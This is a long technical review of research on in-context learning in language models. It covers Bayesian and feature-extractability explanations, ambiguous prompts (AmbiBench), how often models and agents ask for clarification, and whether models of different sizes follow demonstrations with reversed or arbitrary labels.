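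Most of the models passed the coin-flip test when they generated 25 further flips, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common at 100 flips. In a test with normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a simple medical task in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They deliberately used artificial data and acknowledge that small errors can accumulate as a model generates a long sequence.

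Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian inference, but ask how much this reduces predictive accuracy. They gave two Qwen2.5 models 256 random symbols from an alphabet of two or four. After a small adjustment to prevent probabilities near zero, the models did only 0.011 to 0.039 bits per prediction worse than an exact Bayesian predictor. With few observations, the models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies of the symbols.

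This is good evidence against the claim that Bayesian theory is useless for predicting what models do. It is weaker support for applying the theory to reviews, because a model can count symbols without deciding which property of a text matters.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the error in models' coin-flip predictions to the prior in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. All the models they tested started with a bias towards heads. Base models largely ignored a sentence stating how biased the coin was, much as base GPT-3 ignored instructions, but example flips shifted their predictions. The updates were roughly Bayesian, except that the models gave older flips less weight.

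Such forgetting would not change the conclusion of the worked example. If each demonstration lost 10% of its weight with every later one, eight contrary demonstrations in a shuffled set of sixteen would count about as much as four at full weight, which would still multiply the odds by several thousand.

Bayesian theory may also be least accurate for ambiguous prompts. In *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind GPT models, on sequences from about 12,000 artificial generators, for which they could compute the ideal Bayesian prediction. Apart from the first few symbols, the models deviated from this ideal most early in a sequence, when many generators were still plausible. Larger models deviated less, but the problem persisted at every size tested. A model's response to an underspecified prompt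 may therefore misrepresent its prior.

### Features that are easy to extract

A model may also prefer a feature because its internal representation makes that feature easy to use. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) calls this extractability and measures it by how quickly a classifier learns to detect the feature accurately.

They then fine-tuned models on data in which a target feature always determined the label and a spurious feature usually accompanied it. In an artificial task with sequences of ten numbers, the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is equally easy to detect, a model learned to ignore the 2 when counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training data. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the model failed to learn it even with a large share of counterexamples.

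The pattern held across 20 pairs of features when models judged whether English sentences were grammatical. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples a model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, all language models older than GPT-3. Training data in which the two features always occur together is the fine-tuning equivalent of an underspecified prompt. With such data, T5 tended to use the target when it was the easier feature. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the preference.

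In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, the share of training labels it matches, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. They generated data with two features and amplified the signal of one to make it more available. When both features matched 90% of labels, networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding layers to nonlinear networks increased it. In images, a network likewise favoured the larger of two coloured shapes.

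These networks had no earlier training that could have taught them that one feature was a more plausible task. So a preference between equally predictive features can arise without anything like a belief about what the user wants.

But availability is hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival ideas of what makes a feature simple, including how well a linear classifier can decode it before training and the length of the shortest program that computes it. A very short program can check a long review for an exclamation mark, but the mark may not be prominent in a language model's representation of the review. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation to the true label, so measurements of availability can partly reflect predictivity. To avoid circularity, researchers would need to measure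 availability before the model learns from the labels.

Si and colleagues caution that extending extractability to in-context learning is not straightforward. Extractability also cannot fully explain the punctuation result. If the tuned GPT-3 model could barely detect the final punctuation mark, it should have guessed, because sentiment matched only eight of the sixteen labels in the prompt and so was useless too. Instead, the model kept following sentiment almost every time.

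### Recognising a task or learning one

That behaviour makes more sense if the model identified the task from the reviews and made little use of how they were paired with labels. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) provides direct evidence that models can work this way. Replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models including GPT-3. The demonstrations helped mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format.

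Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, argue that this is only part of the explanation. They distinguish task recognition, in which a model identifies a task it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns a new mapping from inputs to labels. They isolated recognition by keeping the natural label words but assigning them at random, and isolated learning by removing all hints about the task and replacing the label words with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols. They ran these tests on 16 datasets with models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

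Recognition hardly depended on model size. With only eight randomly labelled demonstrations, the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 percentage points, and neither larger models nor more demonstrations helped much. Learning did depend on size, as small models gained little from extra demonstrations with arbitrary labels, while the largest improved steadily. With 16 demonstrations, davinci and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with correct natural ones. The improvement was smaller on natural language inference than on sentiment. Pan and colleagues point out that most of the experiments by Min and colleagues used models of at most 13 billion parameters. In larger models, replacing correct labels with random ones reduced performance more.

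Davinci's success at task learning is consistent with GPT-3's tendency not to use punctuation, because Pan and colleagues changed only the names of the labels. The model still had to use a standard feature such as sentiment. Learning that "@" stands for positive is different from learning that only the last character of a review matters. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might succeed with arbitrary labels by mapping the pattern back to a concept from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

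Pan and colleagues also found that models associate "0" with negative sentiment, so they randomly reassigned the symbols for every prompt. Si and colleagues always used 0 for negative and 1 for positive, so some of the apparent preference for sentiment may come from the labels. Calibration would not remove this effect, because it corrects a general lean towards 0 but not a link between 0 and negative text. Swapping the two digits would be a simple check.

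Task recognition is partly compatible with Bayesian inference, since a Bayesian learner can infer the task mainly from the inputs, as Xie and colleagues allow. But their theorem does not cover a rule absent from training, and a model that only recognises tasks could not learn one. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during training, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning. A model's balance between the two may therefore depend on its training as well as its size.

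### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares what these explanations predict and adds exposure to benchmark tasks during instruction tuning, which Si and colleagues suggested.

| Explanation | What decides between two equally predictive features | What contrary demonstrations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference | How probable each rule was before the labels | Shift the log odds by a constant amount each, and eventually reverse any preference |
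| Extractability | How easily the model can decode each feature | Work quickly if the new feature is easy to decode |
| Task recognition | Which feature belongs to a familiar task | Work if they point to another familiar task, and otherwise do little |
| Exposure in instruction tuning | Which feature belongs to a task in the tuning data | Do less in the tuned model than in its own base model |

The preference for sentiment over punctuation cannot come from instruction tuning, because the base model davinci had it too. Tuning may have made the preference harder to override, since the tuned model responded less than davinci to demonstrations that contradicted it. But a clean test would need to compare a base model with its own tuned version.

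The contrast between source and punctuation favours task recognition, since sorting texts by topic is a more common task than sorting them by their last character. But source may also be easier to extract, because a film review contains many words that identify it as one. Separating the two explanations requires comparing features that are equally easy to extract but differ in how often they appear as tasks.

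*Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, labelled with one of two invented words, "Baz" or "Rud". When the pairs are plotted as points on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. The researchers varied the angle of this line. They taught Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning.

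With examples in the prompt, the model's dividing line leaned towards the diagonal where the two numbers are equal, as though the task were to say which number is larger. The model overestimated a true angle of 30 degrees and underestimated one of 60. This bias was still detectable after 200 examples per label. It was weaker with fine-tuning, although overall accuracy was similar. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models had qualitatively similar biases.

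The labels were invented words, so the bias is unlikely to come from their meaning. Extractability cannot fully explain it either, because both methods started from the same model with the same representations. Confavreux and colleagues attribute the stronger bias to priors from pretraining. This is plausible because comparing two numbers is a common task in ordinary text, but their experiment did not vary the training text. Researchers could test this explanation directly by training otherwise identical models on text in which number comparisons are common or rare, and checking whether the dividing line moves.

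## Do larger models identify the intended feature better?

A model's preference for one feature over another determines its answers only when the prompt is ambiguous. If an instruction names the intended feature, or a demonstration shows which feature is intended, the prompt has a correct reading. Among the GPT-3 models, size alone did not make models better at finding that reading. A larger base model did worse than a smaller one, and the largest models did well only after training with human feedback.

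### The AmbiBench tasks

Tamkin and colleagues tested this in 2022 with AmbiBench, a set of six sentence-classification tasks in three pairs. Every sentence has both features of its pair, but its label, X or Y, depends on only one of them.

| First feature | Second feature | Example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Human or animal subject | Indoor or outdoor location | The duck is in the canyon. |
| Religious or secular leader | Gender of the pronoun | She is in the museum with the judge. |
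| Proper or common noun | Negation or affirmation | Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio. |

The duck sentence gets an X whether X marks animals or outdoor places. Tamkin and colleagues left out features such as full stops and capital letters, which they thought people might represent much more easily than models, so AmbiBench provides no evidence about the shallow features that GPT-3 models were slow to adopt.

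### Two demonstrations and an instruction

In the first experiment, each prompt had two demonstrations whose labels could be explained by either of two features. For example, a hawk in a canyon was labelled X and a director in a museum was labelled Y. The model then had to label a hiker in a meadow, which is X if location matters and Y if the subject does. An instruction above the demonstrations either named the intended feature or replaced its name with "[category withheld]". Each model answered 720 prompts with each kind of instruction. Each paid participant saw one of the same prompts and typed a letter.

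When the instruction omits the category, no learner can beat 50% on average, because whichever feature it follows is the intended one only half the time. Preferences can therefore be seen only in the scores for single features. People scored 100% when negation was the intended feature, so they apparently assumed that "not" was what mattered in the sentence. Tamkin and colleagues saw no such bias in the models. Only 84 people took part in this experiment, about seven for each combination of feature and instruction, so the human preference is plausible but not well measured.

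When the instruction named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and the feedback-trained models text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 came close. All the others did fairly poorly, including the base model davinci, the smaller feedback-trained models, and Jurassic-1 Jumbo, a 178-billion-parameter base model from AI21. In this experiment, only large models with feedback training reliably followed a simple instruction.

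### Twenty demonstrations

The second experiment still withheld the category but gave up to 20 demonstrations, in which the two features varied independently. Suppose the first sentence is about a duck in a canyon and its label is X. A bear in a museum would show whether X stands for animals or for outdoor places, while a student in a museum would not, since both rules give Y. Each demonstration after the first has a one-in-two chance of distinguishing the two rules, so after five demonstrations only one prompt in sixteen is still ambiguous.

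Tamkin and colleagues again used 720 prompts per model and recruited 96 people, who saw the correct answer after each guess. They also computed the score of an ideal Bayesian learner that guesses until the demonstrations single out one feature and makes no mistakes afterwards. This score slightly understates what is possible, because a learner can also be right when the two remaining rules give the same answer.

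All the models and the human participants did much worse than this learner. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 beat the human participants, while curie and Jurassic-1 Jumbo roughly matched them. The table compares the two sizes of GPT-3 with the most surprising result.

| | curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) | davinci (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About level with people | Worse than curie |
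| With human-feedback training | Worse than the base model | Better than people |

The effects of model size and feedback training depended on each other. Davinci beat curie only when both had feedback training, and feedback training did not improve curie. Jurassic-1 Jumbo did better than the base davinci model, although it is almost exactly the same size and also had no feedback training, so something besides these two factors matters. Trouble with the answer format cannot explain the differences, because by the end of the 20 demonstrations even the smallest models always answered X or Y.

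Tamkin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that neither scale nor feedback training alone is enough to approach or exceed human accuracy. That fits the instruction experiment better than this one, where curie was about as accurate as people despite having neither. As in the experiments by Si and colleagues, differences in pretraining make the effect of feedback training hard to isolate. The comparison between the two base models avoids this problem. Tamkin and colleagues caution against calling the best models superhuman, since their participants were one sample of people and may have tired over 20 sentences.

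### Using evidence is different from having a preference

A strong preference cannot by itself produce a high score in the second experiment. A model that always sorted by animals would be right every time when the subject was the intended feature and about half the time when location was, for an average of 75%. To do better, it has to change its rule when the labels contradict that rule. A model could still score well if it leaned heavily towards one feature before seeing any labels, provided a few labels were enough to change its answers.

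The same model can be good at identifying some intended features and poor at identifying others. Text-davinci-002 was among the best models on AmbiBench, but in experiments by Si and colleagues it kept classifying reviews by sentiment after seeing eight whose labels matched only their punctuation. Models tested on AmbiBench choose between familiar categories, such as animals and outdoor places, so a high score does not imply that a model will use whatever feature the labels indicate.

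Tamkin and colleagues also tested text-davinci-002 on a more practical task, writing commands to create online storage for a company's users. Both demonstrations happened to involve Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. For a new user with a non-Japanese name, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another. It switched far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones, which is a troubling disparity. After one more demonstration, which used a name of the same origin as the new user's and showed that names should not affect location, the model was nearly perfect on other names from that group.

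### Fine-tuning on ambiguous examples

It is not obvious why feedback training should help a model choose between features. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training data, which included some instructions with demonstrations, may have contained ambiguous cases. They could not inspect the data, so they tested whether training on such cases would help a model choose the intended feature.

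They fine-tuned the base model davinci on 272 prompts from four of the six tasks, 68 per task, and tested it on the other two. They did this three times, holding out a different pair of tasks each time. The fine-tuned models matched text-davinci-002 on all three pairs and appeared to beat it over the first eight demonstrations.

A control version of the training produced no improvement. It used the same kinds of sentences, but only one feature varied within each prompt. For example, a prompt might mention both people and animals, but all of them indoors. The model could learn the format and practise classifying sentences without having to work out which of two varying features determined the label.

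Davinci had 175 billion parameters both before and after fine-tuning, so its size didn't cause its original weakness. The gain carried over to features absent from the fine-tuning data, so davinci could presumably already detect those features but had failed to use the labels to choose between them. This makes the explanation for the feedback-trained models more credible, though it doesn't show what was in OpenAI's data. The test also made transfer easy, because all the tasks used short template sentences with two possible features.

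### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations in newer models

The October 2026 paper *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* compares two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's openly released family of models. It illustrates ambiguity using the demonstrations "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris", which fit both "name the capital" and "name the largest city". Adding "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" would rule out "name the capital".

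The experiment used two other tasks, matching countries with sports and matching companies with people such as their founders. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Demonstrations | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 2 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 | 42.1 |
| | 4 | 15.1 | 41.0 | 26.7 | 54.2 |
| | 8 | 16.4 | 55.9 | 20.2 | 60.2 |
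| People | 2 | 73.5 | 90.8 | 71.3 | 94.0 |
| | 4 | 77.5 | 95.0 | 70.8 | 93.1 |
| | 8 | 82.0 | 99.0 | 64.8 | 84.5 |

The larger model always scored higher on sports, and it needed fewer demonstrations to benefit from identifying ones. With two demonstrations, using identifying rather than ambiguous ones raised accuracy by 15.6 percentage points for the larger model and 5.4 for the smaller. With eight, the gains were almost equal, at 40.0 and 39.5 points. On people, the larger model did worse in five of the six comparisons, and its accuracy with identifying demonstrations fell from 94.0% to 84.5% as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight. Only on sports did the accuracy gap between ambiguous and identifying demonstrations widen as more were given.

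The evidence is therefore much stronger for an effect of clear demonstrations than for any effect of size. But each pool contained only ten pairs, and the pools may have differed in ways other than ambiguity. For instance, the identifying sports examples used distinctive national sports, which may also have made it clearer what kind of answer to give.

A separate experiment with small transformers avoids this problem. The networks had to infer from demonstrations whether a rule was addition, subtraction or multiplication, in arithmetic that wraps around at 17. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three rules, so the researchers could use them as uninformative demonstrations. With eight demonstrations, the error in identifying the task was 0.45 when a quarter of them were informative on average, and 0.06 when all of them were. With 32 demonstrations, about eight of them informative, the error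 was still 0.13.

Current models can also combine a description with demonstrations very well, but mostly when they reason step by step before answering. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave models numbers scattered around an unknown mean, along with a sentence about where that mean was likely to lie. The most precise descriptions carried as much information as 36 of the numbers. Without reasoning, no model got a third of the value that an ideal Bayesian predictor would get from these descriptions. With reasoning, four of the six models, ranging from GPT-6 Sol to Qwen3.5 9B, had almost the same error as the ideal predictor. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b did worse than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, partly because of arithmetic mistakes. Estimating a number is simpler than identifying the feature a user has in mind, so the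 result shows only that a small model can weigh these two kinds of evidence well.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

When a prompt doesn't give enough evidence to identify the intended feature, a model can ask the user. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question, "Who played Annie?", has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. The ambiguity in these questions is in the input rather than the task, but a model can ask for clarification in either case.

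When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, nine of the models flagged between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but GPT-4 flagged only 15%. When the models were just asked to answer, they requested clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous questions. They generally did so even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The claim that they recognise it is weaker than it sounds, because most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o, for example, flagged 80.3% of the ambiguous questions and 61.9% of the clear ones. When each model's accuracy on the two groups is averaged, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. By this measure, the larger model did better in three of four pairs of the same family, usually by a few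 points. The prompt asked for a direct answer, which probably discouraged clarifying questions. The paper is also inconsistent about whether its Claude models were version 3.5 or 4.5.

Newer agents make the same mistake when the task is ambiguous. *Ambig-DS* tested five agents on 51 tasks in which either of two data columns could plausibly be the one to predict. The agents built a model for the wrong column on 39% to 63% of the tasks without flagging the ambiguity. GPT-5.4 chose wrongly more often than the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano (63% against 47%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than Gemini 3 Flash (39% against 43%). Allowing one clarifying question reduced wrong choices to 2% to 24%, but the agents were less reliable at deciding when to ask. Under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked on 94% of the tasks with an ambiguous column and on none of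 the clear ones. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked when the task left out how the work would be scored.

The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models in each of four agent programs, which manage the model's context and tools. When instructions were incomplete, models asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one program and 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates when instructions were complete and the lowest when they were not. Success required obeying restrictions that some prompts left out, so part of the drop was unavoidable.

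Training can teach a fairly small model to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models ask about everything or ask questions too vague to help. They instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for asking when a query was ambiguous, and for asking questions whose answers made the correct response more probable. On three sets of clarification tasks, the trained model outperformed the strongest competing method, which used a larger model.

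## Do larger models follow examples that contradict what they already know?

The labels X and Y in AmbiBench had no meaning, so a model could adopt either rule without contradicting anything it had learned in training. Words like "positive" and "negative" do have meanings, so when the examples in a prompt swap these labels, a model must either keep to the ordinary sense of the words or follow the reversed rule. Wei and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more likely to follow the reversed rule. The effect of size is probably real, but training matters at least as much, and later experiments show that some small models can reverse their answers too.

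### Reversed labels in five model families

Wei and colleagues tested three OpenAI model families (GPT-3, InstructGPT and the Codex programming models). They also tested Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and financial news, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, so 32 in a two-class task, with a new set for every test input.

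The researchers scored answers against the true labels. When every label in the demonstrations is reversed, a score well below 50% therefore shows that the model has learned the reversed rule. A score of 50% shows at most that the demonstrations have cancelled the model's tendency to use the label words in their ordinary sense.

Averaged over the tasks, text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so its drop was about 84% of a full reversal. The lowest PaLM score with reversed labels was 31%. The GPT-3 base models fell only to about chance, and no Flan-PaLM model scored clearly below chance.

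Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, performed at chance on two of the six tasks even with correct labels, so it had no useful prior knowledge to override there. This explains only part of its result, because if it had been 80% accurate on the other four tasks and had reversed every answer, its average accuracy would have been about 30%.

### Does the ability emerge with size?

Wei and colleagues call overriding a prior an emergent ability of scale, meaning that large models have it and small models don't. Davinci is hard to reconcile with this claim, because it did not reverse its answers despite having an estimated 175 billion parameters, almost three times as many as the middle PaLM model. They address this by counting all the GPT-3 models as "small" because they behave alike. This reasoning is circular, since no large model can be a counterexample if any model that fails to reverse its answers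 counts as small.

The other OpenAI families don't settle the matter, because their sizes are unknown and text-davinci-002 differs from davinci in more than size.

PaLM offers the best-controlled comparison because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. The larger PaLM models followed reversed labels more, though the trend was weaker than in InstructGPT. This is good evidence that size helps, but each model is roughly eight times the size of the one below it, so the three are too far apart to show whether the ability appears suddenly at some threshold or improves steadily. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* later found an effect in the same direction in other model families.

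How large a model must be to follow contradictory examples also depends on the task. When models had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, their accuracy fell at every size, including the smallest in each family. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. One possibility is that "subjective" and "objective" are less familiar labels than "positive" and "negative", so the models would have a weaker prior to overcome.

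### Labels with no meaning

A model might fail to follow reversed labels because it can't learn a rule from demonstrations, or because it can learn the rule but fails to override the labels' ordinary meanings. To distinguish these explanations, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so that the model still had a rule to learn but the rule didn't conflict with what the labels ordinarily mean.

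Larger models generally lost little accuracy from this change, while small ones lost a lot. On sentence entailment, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but much better at 540 billion. On hate speech, accuracy jumped earlier, between 8 and 62 billion. On several other tasks, including film-review sentiment, even small models did better than guessing. Davinci was again the exception, losing more accuracy on many tasks than any smaller GPT-3 model.

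Some mid-sized models gave very different results in the two experiments. On film reviews, text-curie-001 followed the foo/bar rule 74 percentage points more often than the reversed rule. It could evidently learn from the demonstrations, so its trouble with reversed labels came from what the label words mean. Pan and colleagues found a different weakness in small models, which gained little from demonstrations with arbitrary labels.

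Wording elsewhere in the prompt can also make a model rely on its prior again. When the researchers kept the unrelated labels but replaced "Input" and "Output" with words that described the task, such as "Review" and "Sentiment", the smallest Codex model did worse on all three tasks tested, while the largest was almost unaffected.

They also ran a test that helps show whether the labels 0 and 1 hinted at sentiment in the experiments by Si and colleagues. In code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model, swapping the two digits did not consistently hurt performance the way reversing real label words did. The digits probably hint only weakly at sentiment, at least in that model.

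Larger models also seemed to learn rules that depended less on the source of the demonstrations. With foo/bar labels, text-ada-001 scored 80% when the demonstrations and test inputs came from the same collection of film reviews, but 54% or 44% when they came from different collections. Text-davinci-001 scored 92% or 93% in all these cases.

A numerical task gives weaker evidence that size is what matters. The models saw lists of whole numbers, each labelled by whether its weighted sum was above or below a hidden threshold, and had to classify a new list. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points and the smaller ones by at most 9. But PaLM-540B was no better than PaLM-8B on lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fitted in its prompt. PaLM was the one family whose models differed only in size, and Wei and colleagues conclude that some other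 property of the Codex models must have been responsible for the largest one's advantage.

### Different training at the same size

Flan-PaLM and PaLM have the same sizes and pretraining, so comparing them shows the effect of instruction tuning. Tuning made the models better at learning rules from examples labeled "foo" and "bar", with an average gain of 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but worse at following reversed labels. Wei and colleagues infer that tuning strengthens the ability to learn from demonstrations, but strengthens reliance on prior knowledge more.

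This can't be true of every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and had the lowest score that the paper singles out. The difference may come from the tuning data. Flan-PaLM was trained largely on standard language tasks with their usual labels, which would reward a model for relying on the ordinary meanings of label words.

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, tried to undo the effect. They trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts from 22 datasets, removing the instructions and replacing the natural labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model could work out the task only from the demonstrations. None of this training used reversed labels.

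They then tested the models on new tasks with reversed labels, this time counting an answer as correct if it followed the reversed rule. Symbol tuning raised the average score by 26.5 points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion one and 34.0 in the largest. These are big gains for models that stayed the same size. But the scores started very low and rose only to about chance on average, although the models clearly followed the reversed labels on some tasks.

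The original PaLM models did no better than the symbol-tuned ones on this test. The earlier PaLM score of 31% therefore looks less general, since it came from other tasks and used 16 demonstrations per class instead of 4.

With unrelated labels, symbol tuning made up for a large difference in size. When the prompt included an instruction, the symbol-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 58.2%, slightly above the 57.0% of the ordinary 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM model. On prompts with natural labels, symbol tuning lowered the smaller model's score by 6 to 7 points, but the larger models improved on these prompts too.

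### Answers and confidence

Accuracy depends only on which label a model favours, so it can miss how strongly the labels' original meanings still influence the model. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also measured the probabilities that models gave the labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They used LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and added demonstrations until the prompt was full.

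Kossen and colleagues found that the models learned reversed labels well enough to beat chance, and they dispute the claim that small models do not change their answers. But the models remained less certain of the reversed labels than of the ordinary ones, and their certainty levelled off as the prompt filled with examples. Kossen and colleagues conclude that label relationships learned in pretraining have a lasting effect that examples in the prompt cannot overcome.

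The conclusion is about confidence, and it can be true even if a model gives the reversed answer most of the time. It also applies only to prompts short enough for these models to handle, so it doesn't show what thousands of demonstrations would do.

Reversing the labels made the models less certain, and this effect was not consistently smaller in larger models. Kossen and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the labels. For film reviews, reversing the labels raised entropy by 0.52 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, 0.48 in the 13-billion one and 0.17 in the 70-billion one. For news topics, the increase grew with model size, from 0.75 to 0.95 to 1.00.

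A lasting gap between ordinary and reversed labels is a problem for the Bayesian account of in-context learning. A Bayesian learner should eventually be as sure of the reversed rule as of the ordinary one, provided that it expects the same rate of labelling errors under both. The account fits better with the finding that models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary letters next and reversed labels slowest. This is the order one would expect if prior knowledge helped with ordinary labels, had no bearing on arbitrary letters and interfered with reversed labels.

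Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped when there were few demonstrations, but the advantage disappeared as more were added. Kossen and colleagues also switched between ordinary and reversed labels partway through some prompts. After equal numbers of each, the models leaned towards whichever rule had come last. A few contradictory examples just before the question can therefore affect the answer more than the same examples at the start.

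More demonstrations may still change the answers. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with models of about 8 billion parameters. In one test, they rotated the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, so that each word stood for a different sentiment. The model eventually used the rotated labels, but it needed substantially more demonstrations than it did to adopt an unusual persona in the paper's other tests.

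Fine-tuning seems to work better than prompting alone when examples contradict what a model already knows. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model reads a series of steps and decides whether they lead back to the start, with "yes" and "no" reversed. Prompting alone did very badly. Fine-tuning did much better, especially when the training prompts also contained demonstrations.

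### An override rate of exactly zero

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (November 2025) appears to show that small models can't reverse labels at all. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations per prompt. The "semantic override rate" was exactly zero for every model and task.

This number follows from the definition and would be the same for any model. Write $y$ for the true label of an input, $\phi(y)$ for the reversed label and $f(x)$ for the model's answer. The override rate is

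$$P\big(f(x) = y \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = \phi(y)\big).$$

The reversed label is never the true label, so no answer can match both. A model that followed the reversed rule perfectly would also have an override rate of zero.

In the same paper, after eight demonstrations with reversed labels, 52.6% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with those labels on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. Both figures are close to chance, so the demonstrations had roughly cancelled the model's prior. With eight correct demonstrations, the model was 92.5% and 93.7% accurate on the two sets.

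The full results include models that followed the reversed rule more often. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the true labels on the first set of reviews, so a low score again means that the model followed the reversed rule.

| Model | 8 correct labels | 1 reversed | 2 reversed | 4 reversed | 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9 | 78.5 | 83.4 | 66.4 | 37.4 |
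| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5 | 86.6 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7 | 87.0 | 87.9 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The Llama base model followed the reversed rule on more than 60% of the reviews, although it has less than a twentieth of davinci's parameters. All five scores were still falling between four and eight demonstrations, so more demonstrations might well have produced stronger reversal. These figures do not fit Krishna Kumar's conclusion that prompts cannot override label meanings at these sizes.

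Size had no steady effect in the Gemma models. The 4-billion-parameter model followed reversed labels least, and the 1-billion and 12-billion models were fairly close to each other. The two Llama models allow a comparison between a base model and its own tuned version, which was impossible with davinci and text-davinci-002. After eight reversed demonstrations, the base model had lower accuracy than the tuned version on four of the five two-label tasks. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in PaLM.

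The prompts also made reversal harder than in the earlier work. Each one began by asking the model to classify the review's sentiment as POS or NEG, so the demonstrations contradicted an explicit instruction as well as the meaning of the labels. An instruction-tuned model that answers correctly may simply be following that instruction. Each prompt also had only eight demonstrations, a quarter of the 32 that Wei and colleagues used.

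### Small models that follow the demonstrated labels

Other recent work suggests there may be no size threshold. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared transformers with other designs, including Mamba models, which read a text by updating a running summary of it. On one group of tasks, all the models learned reversed labels to some extent, including the smallest, which had 1.2 billion parameters. Models with attention, the core mechanism of transformers, improved most as demonstrations were added. But the study measured improvement over the starting score, and a model can improve without fully reversing its answers.

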